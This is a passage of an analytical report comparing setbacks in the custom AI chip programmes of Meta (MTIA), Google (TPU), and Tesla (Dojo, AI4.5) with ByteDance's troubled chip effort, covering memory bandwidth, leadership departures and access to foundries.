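Meta also corrected some hardware problems without a new tape-out. In stress tests, about 1% of servers lost contact with an MTIA 2i chip because several components were each waiting for another to finish. A software update prevented this by moving some data into the chip's own memory. Meta tested around 3,000 chips at higher clock speeds and found it could safely run them at 1.35 GHz instead of the planned 1.1 GHz, which raised throughput by 5% to 20% in offline tests.

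But MTIA 2i succeeded at an easier job than the one ByteDance has in mind. Coburn and colleagues call it unsuitable for large language models. When they tried it with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model with eight billion parameters, it read prompts quickly enough, but its external memory made it too slow at writing answers. At one byte per parameter, the chip must read eight gigabytes for every token, so the memory's bandwidth of 205 gigabytes a second allows at most about 26 tokens a second for a single request, which would be of little use for Doubao.

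ByteDance also depends on recommendation models, according to SemiAnalysis. A chip too slow for Doubao might still be useful for recommending videos, although no source reports that ByteDance plans to use its chip this way.

### Meta's programme in 2026

By March 2026, Meta had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, according to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). The company renamed the first two designs MTIA 100 and MTIA 200 and announced four more:

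- MTIA 300, for training recommendation models, which was already in production
- MTIA 400 (code name Iris), for generative AI as well as recommendations, which had finished laboratory tests
- MTIA 450 (Arke), mainly for generative AI inference, due in early 2027
- MTIA 500 (Astrid), also for inference, due later in 2027

All four use HBM, which Meta had avoided in MTIA 2i. Meta now considers HBM bandwidth the most important factor in the speed of generative AI inference. MTIA 450 has twice the HBM bandwidth of MTIA 400, and MTIA 500 has 50% more than MTIA 450.

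Meta (2026) has published production results for its MTIA 300 chip. On a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters, spread over 40 chips, communication between the chips took about a quarter as long as on an equivalent GPU cluster. On a GPU, the circuits that exchange data also do the model's arithmetic, so each job slows the other. MTIA 300 has separate engines for exchanging data, and heavy communication slows its arithmetic by less than 0.5%, compared with more than 20% on some GPUs.

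The status of MTIA 400 is less certain. In July, The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026) relayed a Reuters report about an internal memo, which said that Iris had passed six weeks of testing without major problems and would enter production in September. Meta doesn't appear to have confirmed that production began then. (The article also calls Iris the first AI chip that Meta has prepared to manufacture, which is wrong.)

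The first 12 samples of MTIA 450 arrived from TSMC on 1 September. They performed within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations, and on the first day they ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Yee Jiun Song, the vice-president of engineering who oversees the programme, gave these details in a Bloomberg interview carried by Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”*. Several months of testing remained, but Meta had predicted the chip's performance quite accurately, six years after designing one that disappointed it.

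Meta's overlapping schedule also protects its chip programme if one design is poor, because another soon follows. Griffin and Ludlow report in *Meta preparing to deploy four new homegrown chips to handle AI* that Song's team usually needs two years to take a chip from design to production. But Meta works on several chips at once and reuses large parts of them, so it aims to finish a new one roughly every six months. The coverage of ByteDance mentions one successor and perhaps a separate chip like Groq's, so each design probably matters more to ByteDance.

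Since 2022, Meta has cancelled Olympus, a chip for both training and inference that would have arrived in 2028 or 2029. Song said that Meta wanted to concentrate on inference, partly because a chip that does both jobs might cost 30% more. The Information had reported in February that Meta was struggling with the design. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), a very critical SemiAnalysis article, adds that the software was far from ready. All three explanations could be true.

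Meta's chip team has also lost people. Meta bought the chip start-up Rivos in 2025, gaining more than 400 employees. Ma and colleagues report that Meta later laid off about 30% of the Rivos engineers, that a Rivos co-founder left, and that other chip engineers went to start-ups, Arm and Nvidia. Amin Firoozshahian, the first author of Meta's 2023 paper on MTIA, had also left by the time the 2025 paper appeared. The MTIA 450 samples still arrived, which is good evidence that a large chip programme can continue after losing important people, though it doesn't show how much better or faster the work would have been if they had stayed.

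### Google after Jonathan Ross

Jonathan Ross started the side project that became Google's TPU and helped design the first chip. In 2016 he founded Groq, whose inference chips are reportedly a model for one of ByteDance's projects.

The TPU was past its riskiest stage by then. Google had been running the first version in its data centres since 2015, and the programme is now in its eighth generation. Jacobs reports in *Meta doubles down on custom AI chips with Broadcom deal through 2029* that Google has a long-term agreement with Broadcom to develop and supply future TPUs, and that the AI company Anthropic is due to get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027.

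Google lost an inventor of the TPU when Ross left, but he was not in charge of the chip. He had already moved to X, Google's division for speculative projects. Google's 2017 paper on the first TPU has more than 70 authors, including Ross, so knowledge of the chip was widely shared. The paper's first author, Norman Jouppi, was still publishing papers on new TPUs in 2026.

This is a better precedent for ByteDance's DPU than for its AI chip, because the DPU is already in service, as the TPU was in 2016. The closest equivalent to losing the AI chip's leader would have been Jouppi leaving Google in 2014, while the first TPU was still in development, but that didn't happen.

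Ross's departure did cost Google something, because he went on to run a competitor. Shi could do the same.

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla's case looks the most alarming for ByteDance, because the carmaker lost the head of a chip project and closed the project at about the same time. The project was Dojo, a supercomputer that Tesla designed around its own D1 chip to train its driving software. The main events were:

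1. Ganesh Venkataramanan, who led Dojo, left in late 2023, and Peter Bannon took over.
2. In January 2024, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Dojo "a long shot" and said that Tesla was also using Nvidia chips.
3. Venkataramanan and two other former Tesla employees founded a company called DensityAI. About 20 members of the Dojo team had joined it by August 2025.
4. On 23 July 2025, Musk suggested that the next Dojo chip and AI6, a future Tesla inference chip, could become "basically the same chip". Tesla also agreed a $16.5 billion deal that month for Samsung to manufacture AI chips.
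5. In early August, Bloomberg reported that Bannon was leaving and that Musk had ordered Dojo to close. Musk then confirmed the change of plan on the social network X.

Most of these details come from Bloomberg's *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Disbands Dojo Supercomputer Team, Unwinding Key AI Effort* (2025) shows that the report was out by 8 August.

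Bloomberg broke the news of Bannon's departure and the closure together, so the public record doesn't show which came first or whether one caused the other. Musk said he closed Dojo because it made no sense for Tesla to divide its resources between two very different chip designs. He also called the second Dojo an evolutionary dead end, according to TechNews (2026). His remarks in July suggest that he was considering merging the two designs before Bloomberg reported Bannon's departure.

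Dojo is weak evidence that a leader's exit can end a programme, because the project continued for more than a year and a half after one leader, Venkataramanan, left. His departure did more damage later, when some of his former team followed him to DensityAI. ByteDance could also lose staff later if Shi starts a company or joins a competitor that is hiring.

Tesla told the rest of the Dojo team to move to other computing projects, so it kept some of their experience. It also still had a chip programme, which put all its effort into AI5, AI6 and their successors. Musk said these chips would be excellent for inference and fairly good for training.

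Five months later, on 18 January 2026, Musk wrote that the AI5 design was in good shape and that Tesla would restart work on Dojo3, according to *Musk says Tesla will restart work on chip project Dojo3* (Whitley, 2026). In the same post, he invited engineers to apply for jobs. The original Dojo project was supposed to train driving software on the ground, but Dojo3 would be for "space-based AI compute", according to *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"* (TechSpot, 2026).

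AI5 has made more solid progress. In *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory issues*, Arora reports that Musk said in April that the chip had reached tape-out, with full-scale production expected in 2027. TSMC and Samsung will both manufacture it.

### The AI4.5 cancellation

Tesla later had problems with another chip, AI4.5, which it had intended for cars. The Information reported on 2 December 2026 that the company had scrapped the chip because of problems with memory bandwidth. According to udn's *馬斯克傳放棄特斯拉車用AI4.5晶片開發計畫 因記憶體頻寬問題卡關*, the chip could not transfer data fast enough. Tesla did not immediately comment, according to the Reuters story published by CNA as *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory bandwidth issues, The Information reports*.

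Musk had partly confirmed the problem a week earlier, when he said Tesla had reduced AI4.5's memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes because of memory costs and bandwidth constraints. Using fewer memory chips can lower bandwidth, because each chip has its own connection to the processor, but using the same number of lower-capacity chips need not. It is unclear from the reports which Tesla chose.

Tesla is now considering whether to adapt AI5 and AI6 for cars, perhaps in versions that use less power and so reduce a car's range less. The Information describes both chips as designed mainly for robots and data centres. But Musk said in January that AI5 would make Tesla's cars "almost perfect", which is hard to reconcile with that description, so adapting AI5 may be a smaller change than it sounds.

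AI4.5 shows that even a company with years of experience can misjudge memory bandwidth. ByteDance's chip does a different job and may use a different type of memory, so Tesla's mistake doesn't make bandwidth any more likely to be the fault in it. AI4.5 also shows how a company with several designs can drop one. Tesla's cars already run on AI4, which Samsung makes, and AI5 has reached tape-out.

### How ByteDance compares

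| Company and setback | Stage of the chip | Team | Foundry | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, weak chip, 2022 | Small test deployment | Hundreds of people contributed to the second chip | TSMC | Bought Nvidia GPUs and funded a successor |
| Google, Ross's exit, 2016 | In use in data centres | More than 70 authors on the first paper | TSMC | Expanded the programme |
| Tesla, Dojo's closure, 2025 | First chip in use, later ones in development | About 20 people had left; total unpublished | TSMC and Samsung | Moved staff to other projects, later revived the name |
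| ByteDance, weak chip and Shi's resignation, 2026 | Past tape-out, successor in development | More than 500 people on AI chips | Probably SMIC from now on | Reportedly plans to spend more |

ByteDance compares well on staff, but its timing is worse than in the other cases. Google lost Ross after its first chip had succeeded, and the coverage of Meta's failed test doesn't mention a change of leader. ByteDance has to replace the head of its team while the team works out how to improve on a disappointing chip, and none of the three companies offers a clear precedent for that.

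Access to foundries is the biggest difference. Meta made its first chip on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and its second on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which generally lets designers fit more circuits into the same area and run them faster. ByteDance can't count on a similar improvement, and if it moves to SMIC, the successor chip might even use an older process. Its engineers would then need to get most of the extra performance from the design and the software. Meta's experience suggests that they could gain a lot that way, but Meta also had a better process.

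Meta could also wait, because it could buy the billions of dollars' worth of GPUs it needed from Nvidia. Tesla likewise planned to rely more on Nvidia and AMD when it closed Dojo. ByteDance has no equally dependable supplier, so a delay will probably hurt it more than it hurt Meta, and it has a stronger reason than Tesla had to keep developing its own chips.
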